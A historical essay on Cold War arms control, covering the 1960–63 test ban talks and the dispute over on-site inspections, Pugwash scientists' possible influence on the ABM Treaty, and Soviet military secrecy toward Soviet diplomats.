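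Participants were supposed to pass on what they learned, quietly, to people they knew in government. Western organisers therefore liked to invite scientists with official connections, such as Jerome Wiesner, an American engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Among the Soviet scientists, Rotblat names the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Igor Tamm as two who spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. The Soviet group had shown little of this independence in 1960, but both men would soon sign something their government had not accepted.

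### The official talks, 1960 to 1962

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty in stages. It would immediately ban most tests, but would cover underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts equated that magnitude with about 20 kilotons and expected to need roughly twenty on-site inspections a year in the Soviet Union. In March the Soviet government accepted the threshold, provided that everyone also paused smaller tests. On 26 July, according to Jacobson and Stein, it proposed three inspections a year.

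The threshold rested on a mistake that an exchange of records might have exposed. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, give the formulas that seismologists later worked out for the magnitude m of an explosion of Y kilotons:

- Typical underground explosion in Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

An explosion of magnitude 4.75 had a yield of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the treaty would have restricted Soviet testing much more tightly than either side realised.

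In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported that it had shaken the ground as hard as a five-kiloton nuclear explosion would under American test conditions. The RAND physicist Albert Latter refused to believe it because "they have not given any confirmatory details". Richards and Zavales think the Soviet report was about right. Latter had reason to be suspicious, but the details he wanted were ordinary seismic records of a chemical explosion. The lack of them left the Americans too pessimistic about what they could detect.

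Secrecy about the bombs themselves was more negotiable. Project Vela, the American research programme on detection, called for underground nuclear explosions, and the Soviets suspected that these would double as weapons tests. On 12 July 1960 the United States proposed that each nuclear power put some outmoded bombs into a shared pool and let the others examine the insides. Congress would have had to amend the atomic energy law, and the Soviet Union would have seen secrets that the United States kept from most of its allies. Semen Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, replied that his country planned no explosions and would contribute no bombs. In 1961 the Kennedy administration was willing to show American devices without seeing Soviet ones.

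By then the Soviet government had lost interest in the talks. In March 1961 it demanded that three administrators, one for each bloc and one for the neutral countries, run the control system jointly. It resumed testing that September, and on 28 November it withdrew its acceptance of on-site inspections, claiming that national technical means were enough. The conference collapsed in January 1962, and a new committee of eighteen nations took up the subject in March.

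American seismologists working on Project Vela found that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, not the 100 they had previously estimated. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, reportedly told journalists at Geneva airport on 14 July 1962 that detection stations inside the Soviet Union might not be necessary. According to a State Department *Editorial Note*, Washington sent him a message the same day saying that its position had not changed.

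On 27 August the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties. One would have banned all tests and required inspections, without saying how many. The other would have allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both.

### The black boxes

A few days later Pugwash held its tenth conference, in London. Three Americans and three Soviets signed a statement proposing sealed, unstaffed seismic stations that would record automatically. Journalists and diplomats soon called them "black boxes". Sealing the stations was a possible answer to the West's fear in 1958 of tampering, and automatic recording would spare the Soviet Union a permanent foreign staff. The six wrote that an international commission would then "need to request very few on-site inspections".

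The Soviet signatories were Artsimovich, Tamm and Yuri Riznichenko, the seismologist who had argued with the Americans over magnitudes in 1959. They had signed a text that referred to "very few" inspections, when the official Soviet position that September was to accept none. Either the three men had departed from that position, as Rotblat would have expected, or Moscow had approved the wording to test the American response. Moscow's approval seems more likely, because Soviet officials began hinting at the idea within two months.

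Lloyd Berkner's panel had already recommended unmanned stations in March 1959 to supplement the staffed ones. The panel thought that stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could identify 98 percent of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion. Pugwash added a version that Soviet scientists had signed.

On 3 December 1962 the Soviet delegation in Geneva proposed automatic stations in place of staffed control posts and inspections. A week later it named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the equipment. According to Jacobson and Stein, this was the first time in over a year that the Soviet government had been willing to let any foreigner onto its territory for the sake of a test ban.

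Three stations for the whole country were far fewer than one every 170 kilometres. In Kennedy (1963), *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, the president also objected that all three sites were outside the areas with the most earthquakes. The stations would help to detect tremors, but he doubted that they would identify many as earthquakes, and unidentified tremors led to inspections. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, and suggested that others in Japan, Pakistan and Afghanistan might reduce the number needed on Soviet soil. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three stations.

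Khrushchev thought that British scientists had proposed the boxes in London, whereas Kennedy had heard that the proposal was Soviet. Kennedy added that the American signatories had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. He was right to be cautious, since the only seismologist among the six was Riznichenko. Because the participants had been invited on personal recommendation, the American government could easily disown their agreement.

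Britain and the United States then wanted experts to work out the details together, but the Soviet side insisted that governments accept the principle first. At ten private meetings in January 1963, William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, exchanged technical papers with Soviet diplomats. A second State Department *Editorial Note*, on these meetings, mentions a list of 73 Soviet seismic stations and measurements of background noise at the proposed sites. The negotiators settled on three sites in each country. The Americans lowered their possible minimum for the Soviet Union to seven, but the Soviets would not go above three.

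### Two or three, or eight to ten

The larger dispute was over inspections:

| Date | American figure for the Soviet Union, per year | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | about 20 | 3 |
| Early autumn 1962 | 12 to 20 | none |
| 7 November 1962 | 8 to 10 | none |
| 19 December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |

The American range of 12 to 20 came from a rule of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists had claimed their country had no more than 60 such events a year, which gave 12 inspections. The Americans thought there might be 100 or more and set their limit at 20.

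In late October 1962, during or just after the Cuban missile crisis, Wiesner met in Washington with Yevgeny Fedorov, a friend from Pugwash who had led the Soviet experts in Geneva. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner told him that if Moscow would again accept a small number of inspections, he was confident that the United States could lower its demand. Soviet delegates later said instead that Wiesner had said two or three would open the way to a treaty. Jacobson and Stein maintain that he never meant to suggest three or four. They had interviewed Wiesner, and he read some or all of their manuscript, so this is probably his own view of what he meant. They give no account from Fedorov.

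Dean was meanwhile meeting Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, in New York. *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), written at Foster's request, describes their meetings. In late October Kuznetsov asked whether the United States could accept two or three inspections. Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that if Moscow accepted the principle, it would find the Americans reasonable. On 7 November Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean said this meant nearer to eight or ten than to two or three. Kuznetsov answered that his government would never agree to that.

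On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two to three inspections a year. He said Dean had told Kuznetsov on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Kennedy was delighted that the Soviet Union had accepted inspections again, but replied on 28 December that there had been "some misunderstanding" and that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

Dean wrote his account more than three months after the meetings, to rebut a Soviet accusation, and he asked Foster to put it on the record in Geneva. His dates also conflict with Jacobson and Stein's. They say Kuznetsov read out a draft of Khrushchev's message on 30 October, while Dean says he read a memorandum from Khrushchev on 7 November. But another American official was in the room on 7 November, and Dean reported the figures to Washington, so he is unlikely to have offered two to four inspections. More likely, Kuznetsov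 took "small" and "reasonable" as a hint in October and reported it as one, or somebody in Moscow combined Dean's vague remarks with Wiesner's.

In 1963 Khrushchev told Norman Cousins, a visiting American magazine editor, that he had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three inspections by assuring it that the Americans would then sign. When they asked for more, he said, he felt betrayed and could not go back to his colleagues for another concession. His account is plausible, because he did face opponents at home and in China who thought him too soft on the West, though it also conveniently blamed Washington.

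The January talks deadlocked because the Americans wanted to settle how inspections would work before fixing the number, and the Soviets wanted the number first. In February Foster lowered the American figure to seven. The secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was reportedly ready to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would be enough. Foster argued that three were too few because a country would always have to save one or two inspections until the end of the year, or its rival could cheat safely in December. That would leave only one for most of the year.

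By 1 April the Western governments had set out how an inspection would work. A country would have 60 days after a tremor to request one. The requesting country's own people would lead the team, which would normally have six weeks to search an area of up to 500 square kilometres. The host would fly the team in and could send as many observers as there were inspectors. Soviet delegates refused to discuss any of this, so it is doubtful that a compromise of five inspections would have produced a treaty.

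### Did private talks cause the confusion?

Conversations between scientists probably helped to persuade Soviet officials that the West would accept very few inspections. Some of the Americans at the London conference had said so privately. A few weeks later Wiesner, the president's science adviser, told his Soviet friend Fedorov much the same, and Fedorov could reasonably assume that Wiesner spoke for the White House. Western delegates in Geneva denied the Soviet account of Dean's meetings but never the account of Wiesner's, which hurt their case with the neutral countries on the committee.

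Official diplomacy was no less prone to misunderstanding. Khrushchev's letter cited Dean, a professional negotiator speaking in an arranged meeting. A month earlier, an even more official private channel had also led to a misunderstanding, with no scientist involved. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, used to meet the Soviet ambassador in secret, and the University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* describes the result of one such conversation. Khrushchev's next letter suggested that Moscow thought Washington would accept a long pause in underground tests, but Washington had no intention of doing so without verification.

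There may also have been too little contact. The mistake went uncorrected from early November to late December, and Wiesner and Fedorov might have caught it in a second talk before Khrushchev went to his ministers. Fedorov could not have arranged the trip for this himself, because every journey abroad required exit permission. But Kuznetsov had no such difficulty, and if Dean's account is right, he had already heard the correct figure. More visits by scientists would have helped only if Khrushchev was relying on Fedorov's report rather than Kuznetsov's.

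After Kennedy's letter of 28 December, both sides knew the numbers, but they still failed to agree in January, February and March. The misunderstanding probably harmed the talks by hurting Khrushchev's pride and his standing at home, because he had already used up political support to offer three inspections.

Kennedy also faced political limits at home. Republicans in Congress set up a committee to oppose the treaty, and Edward Teller wrote for the committee that accepting the Soviet terms would mean a test ban without policing. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who supported a ban, privately warned other delegations that the Senate would never approve three inspections.

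### Why there was a treaty in 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and for the first time he did not also ask for a pause in those tests. The American government accepted the next day. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the negotiators initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 25 July.

They could work this fast because the treaty needed no inspections. Each government assumed that it could detect tests above ground from outside the other's territory, and the text does not mention verification. This explains the form of the treaty much better than its date. President Eisenhower had suggested a ban on tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean in April 1959, and the Western draft of August 1962 was nearly identical to the final text. The lack of inspections therefore does not explain why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963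 what he had refused eleven months earlier.

According to Jacobson and Stein, most analysts gave much of the credit for the test ban to the Cuban missile crisis, which brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than ever before. The letters support this. Kennedy and Khrushchev mentioned the test ban in the same exchange that settled the crisis, and in December Khrushchev wrote that with Cuba out of the way they could solve this "far simpler question". Yet the Soviet Union carried out more atmospheric tests that month, and the talks then stalled for half a year. The crisis gave both men a reason to want some agreement, but they learned which one was possible only after they failed to agree on inspections. The growing quarrel between Moscow and Beijing probably mattered too, because it gave Khrushchev less reason to avoid offending China.

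Public alarm over fallout had been growing since 1954, yet more nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year. Radioactivity rose noticeably around the world that spring, and some scientists warned about iodine-131 in milk. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Wiesner recalled that campaigners reminded Kennedy of the health hazard daily. A ban on atmospheric tests removed that hazard almost completely, so it appealed to politicians even though it did little to slow the arms race. Fallout explains Soviet policy less well, since no protest movement could put comparable pressure on Khrushchev.

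An emotional appeal from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, helped bring the governments back to the table after the talks collapsed in January 1962. A year later he asked to join Foster's private talks, but the Soviets did not formally accept British participation until after the fourth meeting. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, lists pressure from allies among the influences on the American position, along with world opinion, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the fear that more countries would get nuclear weapons. Macmillan could not, however, produce an inspection figure that either superpower would accept.

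Both sides also had less to lose from the ban, because by the end of 1962 they had learned most of what they wanted from atmospheric tests and they could continue testing underground. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made an extensive underground programme one of his conditions for supporting the treaty in the Senate.

Pugwash claims in its own history that the conferences played "useful background roles" in preparing the treaty. This modest claim is hard to test. Pugwash's clearest documented contribution is the black box, which was meant for the comprehensive test ban that failed. Pugwash may have helped in less visible ways, for instance by making it normal for people like Wiesner and Fedorov to talk.

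In Moscow the Americans made one last attempt at a comprehensive ban. They had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, and asked for him to meet Soviet seismologists. The Soviets replied that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. Khrushchev had already chosen a partial ban, so this restriction on contact looks more like a result of that decision than a cause of it, though it came when an argument about seismology might have mattered. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963.

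## Archives and interviews: how scientists argued over missile defence

In January 1964, five months after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed, Soviet and American scientists met at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Some of the Americans had come to think that defences against nuclear missiles would make both countries less safe, but leading Soviet participants doubted it. Eight years later the Soviet government signed the ABM Treaty, which kept such defences very small. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) repeats the claim, common among admirers of Pugwash, that the conferences laid the foundations for the treaty.

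Contact between scientists can explain the treaty only if American scientists changed the minds of Soviet scientists, who then changed what their leaders did. The evidence for the first step is good, but the evidence for the second is thin, and the treaty has several other plausible explanations.

### Why a defence might be dangerous

Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, with one warhead per missile, and each thinks it must be able to land 50 warheads on the other to deter an attack. One builds 100 interceptors, each of which can stop at most one warhead. The other side's planners don't know how well the interceptors work, so they assume that each one will stop a warhead. To be sure of landing 50 warheads, they now need 150, so they build 50 more missiles.

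If half the interceptors in fact missed, 100 warheads would get through, as many as before anyone built a defence. If three quarters missed, 125 would get through, and the country with the defence would be worse off than without it. The other side could add the 50 extra warheads without building new missiles, by putting three warheads instead of one on 25 of its old ones.

Defences could also make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each country has 100 single-warhead missiles and 40 interceptors around its cities, and a surprise attack would destroy 70 of the victim's missiles in their silos. The victim could fire back only 30, and the attacker's 40 interceptors might stop them all. Against a full salvo of 100, the same interceptors would let at least 60 through. Interceptors would therefore protect whichever side shot first far better, and in a crisis each government would know that the other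 had a reason not to wait.

The first half of the argument depends on warheads being cheaper than interceptors and on cautious planners assuming the worst about the other side, as American planners did. According to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017), American plans for a general nuclear war began with massive attacks on Soviet missile defences. This remained true after 1972, because the ABM Treaty let the Soviet Union keep a defence around Moscow.

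Soviet officials started from a different intuition. Nazarkin, a Soviet arms negotiator, sums it up in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral". The Soviet military also still wanted to be able to strike first if it believed an American attack was coming. Generals with that plan had no obvious reason to worry that defences give an advantage to the side that strikes first.

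### Changing minds in 1964

The clearest case of persuasion is Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who headed the Soviet Pugwash delegation. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after several informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings thought they were the reason. Accounts of his views differ, and the two witnesses liked to think they had persuaded him. Still, they described a change in one man over a few months, which is better evidence than a general recollection of having been influential.

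The informal meetings probably mattered more than the conferences. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, argues that the scientists needed smaller gatherings than Pugwash to have a political effect. Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow suggested a smaller group, which became the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975. Pugwash introduced the members to one another at a time when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy.

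Some Soviet citizens, including people who never went to Pugwash, turned against missile defence without these meetings, after thinking about it themselves and reading American writing on the subject. But they seem to have been unusually independent. Published American arguments dealt mainly with American interests, and a Soviet reader could easily suspect that an American case against Soviet defences was a trick. In a meeting, a Soviet scientist could question the Americans and also hear them attack their own government's plans.

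### Three days in Moscow

The best surviving record of American and Soviet scientists discussing missile defence is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American minutes of a Study Group meeting at the House of Scientists in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967. Unlike most of the evidence on this subject, the minutes were written before the ABM Treaty, so they could not have been shaped by a wish to take credit for it.

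Besides Doty, the seven Americans included Jerome Wiesner, by then provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Ruina and George Rathjens, both specialists in weapons technology, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The ten Soviet participants included Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist whom the Soviet government had kept from travelling abroad for about thirty years. Because the meeting was in Moscow, he and his colleagues did not need permission to leave the country. Other Soviet attendees, some of them government officials, sat at the back and did not speak.

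Doty opened with the American case. Both countries could live with mutual deterrence as long as each was sure it could retaliate, he said, but missile defences and missiles with several warheads were eroding that confidence. Ruina described the small system that the American government had just decided to build. Its few radars and interceptors would be enough to handle a handful of Chinese missiles but useless against a Soviet attack. He added that Soviet defences had contributed to the decision, because American opponents found it hard to argue against building a system when Moscow might build one anyway.

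Alexander Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether the Americans really meant that missile defences had led to multiple warheads. Rathjens said yes, explaining that the new Poseidon submarine missile and the land-based multiple-warhead missiles were the American response to Soviet defences, and perhaps an overreaction. The arms race described in the small-number example was already under way, and Shchukin heard about it from an American who had no official reason to admit it.

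The Soviet participants also raised objections. Shchukin suspected that a defensive missile could also serve as an offensive one. Kapitsa asked why the Americans worried about mobile land-based missiles when they had praised their own missile submarines for years. Rathjens answered that submarines were big enough to count while under construction. Wiesner conceded that missile defence might be useful if both countries gave up all their missiles under inspection, since it could deal with the few hidden ones. He thought it would be unsettling at any higher number of missiles.

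Soviet participants also persuaded Americans. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian, said he was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive missiles and defences together, which was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. He pointed out that Soviet proposals had always covered both. Doty replied that the old proposals were too vague to be useful, but Wiesner agreed that the two subjects belonged together, and Millionshchikov called this a definite advance.

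The later treaty negotiations showed that the Soviet side had a point. According to Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whose account Nazarkin includes, the United States began the SALT talks wanting mainly to limit defences, while the Soviet Union wanted mainly to limit offensive weapons. In May 1971 they agreed to some limits on both. The usual story of American scientists teaching Soviet ones about strategy leaves this out.

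The Soviet side proposed one of the agenda items, which was how to reduce anti-missile systems and keep them "thin". Six months earlier, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had refused to accept that defences were the problem. By December at least some people whom the Soviet government trusted to meet Americans were ready to discuss cutting missile defences.

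The participants spent the second day on Vietnam. Millionshchikov said he personally could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was fighting a war that might lead to a confrontation. The two governments nevertheless signed the ABM Treaty while the war was still going on.

### How private were the talks?

US officials followed these arrangements closely. In a note dated 2 November, the National Security Council (1967) reported that Millionshchikov had agreed to a meeting on missile defence. The writer thought his agreement showed interest but might also be "a fishing expedition" before official talks.

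On 5 December officials from the State Department and other agencies briefed the American scientists. The *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) record that nearly all of the group thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviets into official talks. The American government had already proposed such talks and was waiting for an answer. In Moscow, Doty told his hosts that the Americans spoke as individuals but that their views on the strategic balance were close to those of the administration.

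Doty's remark made the group more useful to the Soviets, who could take what they heard as a fair guide to American policy. The remark also makes it hard to separate the effect of the private meetings from that of official diplomacy. If a Soviet leader changed his mind in 1968 because of something Doty said, he may have been responding to Doty's argument or to the news that Washington agreed with it.

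### What the leaders heard

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the most thorough case for the scientists' influence in *Unarmed Forces*, which draws on Soviet archives and on interviews with activists and policymakers from both sides. He concludes that people outside government, including scientists, at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

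He begins his case on missile defence with the scientists' access to decision-makers. A small group made the decisions on SALT, including the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin, and the members of a commission on arms control. Several Pugwash scientists knew people in this group or worked under someone who did. Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, had the leaders' respect and is known to have argued for a policy of deterrence at an important meeting on offensive missiles. He was also due to host the Study Group for lunch on its last day in Moscow.

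The Soviet government also monitored what its delegates said. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against them, and the leaders learned of their disagreement. The silent officials at the back of the House of Scientists could report what they heard in December. Evangelista adds that a KGB agent in the Soviet Pugwash group could also have reported to the leadership. In this case, the surveillance that made Soviet delegates cautious may have helped American ideas reach the Kremlin.

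Finally, the Soviet government itself began to argue, in public and in private talks with the Americans, that missile defences could upset the strategic balance. Soviet leaders had clearly become familiar with the idea, but they may not have believed it, since a government that wants a deal has good reason to use arguments the other side already accepts.

All this shows that the scientists had the opportunity to influence policy, but there is very little direct evidence that any of them argued against missile defence to Brezhnev or Kosygin. Soviet leaders took advice on arms control in great secrecy, so such conversations could have happened and left no trace. While writing the book in 1994, Evangelista said the Soviet archives held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (1994). The lack of records is therefore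 weak evidence against him, but it also means that the central step in his case is an inference.

Abrams (2001), reviewing *Unarmed Forces* for Physics Today, called its argument powerful and said that Evangelista had compared the activists' role with alternative explanations. Abrams helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the organisations the book argues were influential, so his praise counts for less than a sceptic's would.

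Others have made bolder claims. Kubbig writes that the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics: The New Soviet Connection* credits Soviet scientists who heard the argument in 1964 with helping to persuade their government. Its only source for this is a 1984 footnote by Raymond Garthoff. He knew the subject well, having worked on SALT for the American government and briefed the Study Group in December 1967, but he could not observe Soviet leaders making up their minds.

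### Millionshchikov's list

One document from the archives seems at first to settle the matter. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a draft memorandum of 24 September 1972 from Millionshchikov's papers, addressed to the presidium of the Academy. It reviews fifteen years of Pugwash and says that governments used several proposals from the conferences "in working out international agreements and treaties". Millionshchikov credited Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements:

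- the Limited Test Ban Treaty
- the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aimed to stop more countries getting nuclear weapons
- the Seabed Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons on the ocean floor
- the Biological Weapons Convention
- the ABM Treaty
- the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles

This is weak evidence of influence. Millionshchikov was reporting on his own work to the body that supervised it, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, when a connection with the treaty made a project look good. His list is also suspiciously long, covering most of the major arms agreements the Soviet Union had signed since 1963, although it omits the 1967 treaty on outer space and the emergency communications link between Moscow and Washington. His word is no better evidence for the claim about missile defence than for the one about the seabed.

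The memorandum is better evidence of how Soviet scientists justified Pugwash to their superiors. According to another passage that Evangelista quotes, the meetings mattered because participants who knew the problems well could "unofficially inform" the government bodies responsible. This at least confirms that Soviet scientists saw passing on what they heard as part of their job and could say so openly inside the Academy.

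### Other reasons for the treaty

Soviet leaders could have heard the argument against missile defences from American officials rather than scientists. On 16 January 1964, the same month as the Udaipur conference, William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, had lunch with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. By Dobrynin's account, which Nazarkin quotes, Foster said that both countries could give up building large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The Soviets responded negatively because work on the system around Moscow had already begun. At Glassboro in 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against missile defences to Kosygin in person.

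Kosygin's refusal at Glassboro shows that hearing the argument from an American official was not enough to persuade him. Scientists may still have had an influence, because a Soviet leader might trust a member of his own Academy more than he trusted McNamara. But in September 1967 McNamara also announced that the United States would build a defence of its own, which is another possible influence on Soviet thinking.

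From then on the Soviet Union faced a race against a richer country, which gave the Americans something to bargain with. The timing fits, since by early November Millionshchikov had agreed to a meeting on missile defence. Unredacted says that the wish to avoid such a race gave Moscow a "powerful impetus" to enter the SALT talks. The National Security Archive reports that by 1970 the Soviets had concluded that a race in missile defences was not in their interest.

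This explanation overlaps with the first half of the scientists' argument, that each side's defences will drive the other to build more. A leader could want to avoid a race for that reason without accepting the second half, about the temptation to shoot first. He could also have worked out the first half by looking at the American budget.

Soviet leaders may also have lost faith in the technology. Some of their own projects had failed, and internal assessments were pessimistic. If all their technical advisers thought an effective defence was impossible, the leaders gave up very little by signing the treaty, whatever they thought about stability. Timerbaev, however, says the Soviet Union was making progress with missile defence when the talks began, and uses this to explain why it preferred to limit offensive weapons. The surviving evidence does not show which view prevailed in the Kremlin,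 and it seems about equally likely that the leaders were still hopeful or had lost hope.

Brezhnev and Kosygin were also eager for a success in arms control, and a treaty with the United States would improve relations in general. These motives explain their interest in an agreement better than their decision to limit missile defences in particular. If they had expected an effective defence within a few years, they would probably have sought a success elsewhere.

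According to the National Security Archive, Nixon's policymakers, for their part, valued the treaty because it could help check the growth of the Soviet missile force. In 1970 their negotiators offered to limit each side to a defence of its capital. Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, apparently expected a refusal, but the Soviets liked the idea, which would have let them keep the system around Moscow. Over the next year or so, Kissinger and Nixon backed away from the proposal and tried to get the Soviets to accept more sites.

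Kissinger was in the House of Scientists in 1967 when his American colleagues explained why missile defences were dangerous. He understood the argument well, yet three years later he was bargaining for more interceptors. Shchukin, who had questioned the Americans closely, went on to join the Soviet delegation at SALT. The Study Group therefore reached people who worked on the treaty, but Kissinger's case shows that this contact is weak evidence of what they did there.

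### How much credit the scientists deserve

If the Soviet leaders had already given up on missile defence, they would probably have signed the treaty with or without the scientists. If they were still hopeful, something had to persuade them that building defences would be a mistake even if the technology worked. The stability argument is the best candidate, but they could have learned it from Foster, McNamara or the American negotiators instead. If these two cases are about equally likely, the chance that the treaty depended on the scientists must be well under half.

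A contribution of that size could still be valuable. The conferences cost very little compared with a missile defence, so raising the chance of a major treaty by even ten percentage points would have been well worth the money. But this is a much more modest claim than saying that Pugwash laid the treaty's foundations, and people who cite the case often shift from the first claim to the second.

They also tend to choose this case because it looks like a success. It is well documented and illustrates how private talks might work: the Soviet scientists had access to their leaders, the Americans met them often enough to answer objections, and the government already had other reasons to want what they were recommending. But a single case can't establish how often such talks succeed, and scholars rarely write long studies of talks that changed nothing. Comparing the ABM Treaty with other cases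 is especially important because political scientists have based theories of expert networks partly on it.

Attention to missile defence may also exaggerate what was at stake. The Soviet Union went on building nuclear warheads rapidly after 1972, and neither country was about to build a defence that could stop a full attack. The Interim Agreement's limits on offensive missiles may have mattered more to the arms race, and there is little sign that the scientists influenced those limits. The ABM Treaty did help later negotiations, and in the 1980s it became the Soviet government's main legal argument against President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.

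According to the Study Group's record, Doty told his hosts in December 1967 that he regretted how little contact the two groups had had over the past three years, and that they might have come to see the strategic balance differently as a result. During those years the Americans had developed multiple warheads, partly in response to Soviet defences that they may have overestimated. With more frequent meetings, each group might have learned sooner how the other side was reacting, and the Americans might have accepted earlier that offensive and defensive weapons had to be discussed together.

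Freer contact between scientists probably would not have brought the treaty forward by much. The U.S. State Department records that President Johnson pressed for an agreement during his last two years in office, while Soviet leaders delayed by linking it to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate. The next month, just before they were due to announce formal talks and a summit, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and SALT did not begin until late 1969. By then the scientists had been arguing about missile defence for almost six years, and the delay in the last two was due to Vietnam and Czechoslovakia rather than to restrictions on contact.

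## Negotiators' testimony: Soviet military secrecy toward its own diplomats

The Soviet military kept secrets from Soviet diplomats as well as from foreigners. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, described his experience of this secrecy at the Musgrove Conference, a meeting of former American and Soviet officials on St Simons Island, Georgia, on 7–9 May 1994. *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust* (Savranskaya and Welch, 1994) contains a transcript of the proceedings.

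Unlike most Soviet scientists, Dobrynin had contact with Americans. He was allowed to leave the Soviet Union, lived abroad for more than two decades and often met American leaders. But he said that he and his colleagues learned everything they knew about nuclear war from American sources, because the Foreign Ministry and the General Staff did not regularly discuss it.

### What the diplomats did not know

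According to Dobrynin, Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons. In his telegrams to Moscow he called the Tupolev Tu-22M bomber the "Backfire", its Western name, because the Russian one was secret. He saw the plane only in a photograph in an American magazine. He once asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, why the diplomats negotiating about bombers could not visit a factory or an airfield to see some. Such visits were impossible because the planes were top secret. Dobrynin described this exchange on 8 May, in a session whose transcript the National Security Archive holds.

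When he went home, friends in the General Staff and the KGB told him a little and asked him not to reveal where he had heard it. He had trained at an aviation institute and could follow technical explanations, but most of his colleagues could not. Some of the questions he asked American officials were his own attempts to find out what was going on.

Dobrynin had a reason to tell the story this way, since diplomats look better if the generals kept information from them. He was also trying to amuse his audience, and he may have exaggerated his story that someone had to explain to Gromyko how missiles fly without a propeller. But his main claim is embarrassing for an ambassador to make, and he made it in front of two Soviet generals who had worked on arms control, Nikolai Detinov and Viktor Starodubov. The generals had argued with a former Foreign Ministry official about whether the Soviet military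 had planned its forces in an orderly way, and Dobrynin thought the truth lay somewhere in between. On secrecy, he said that he agreed with the generals and that only five or six men had known the whole picture.

### General Ogarkov's request

A better-known story, told by Allison (1974) in *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, is about Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior military man on the Soviet delegation when SALT began in 1969. At a formal session, Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the delegation, got confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was far larger. Ogarkov broke Soviet protocol by interrupting to correct him. He then urged a senior American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues".

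The story probably first appeared in John Newhouse's *Cold Dawn* (1973), the history of SALT that gave Allison's article its title. Allison does not name the American or explain how anyone knows Ogarkov's exact words. Semenov's mistake is better attested than the request because it happened in front of both delegations, while other people learned of the request only through the American who heard it. William Van Cleave, a Pentagon adviser to the American delegation, warned senators in July 1972 that written reports of such private conversations could be self-serving and misleading. His testimony is in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973).

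Ogarkov may also have meant something milder than people usually assume. The words attributed to him are consistent with a wish to keep civilians ignorant, but also with a wish to spare Semenov further embarrassment or to discourage the Americans from reciting their intelligence in meetings.

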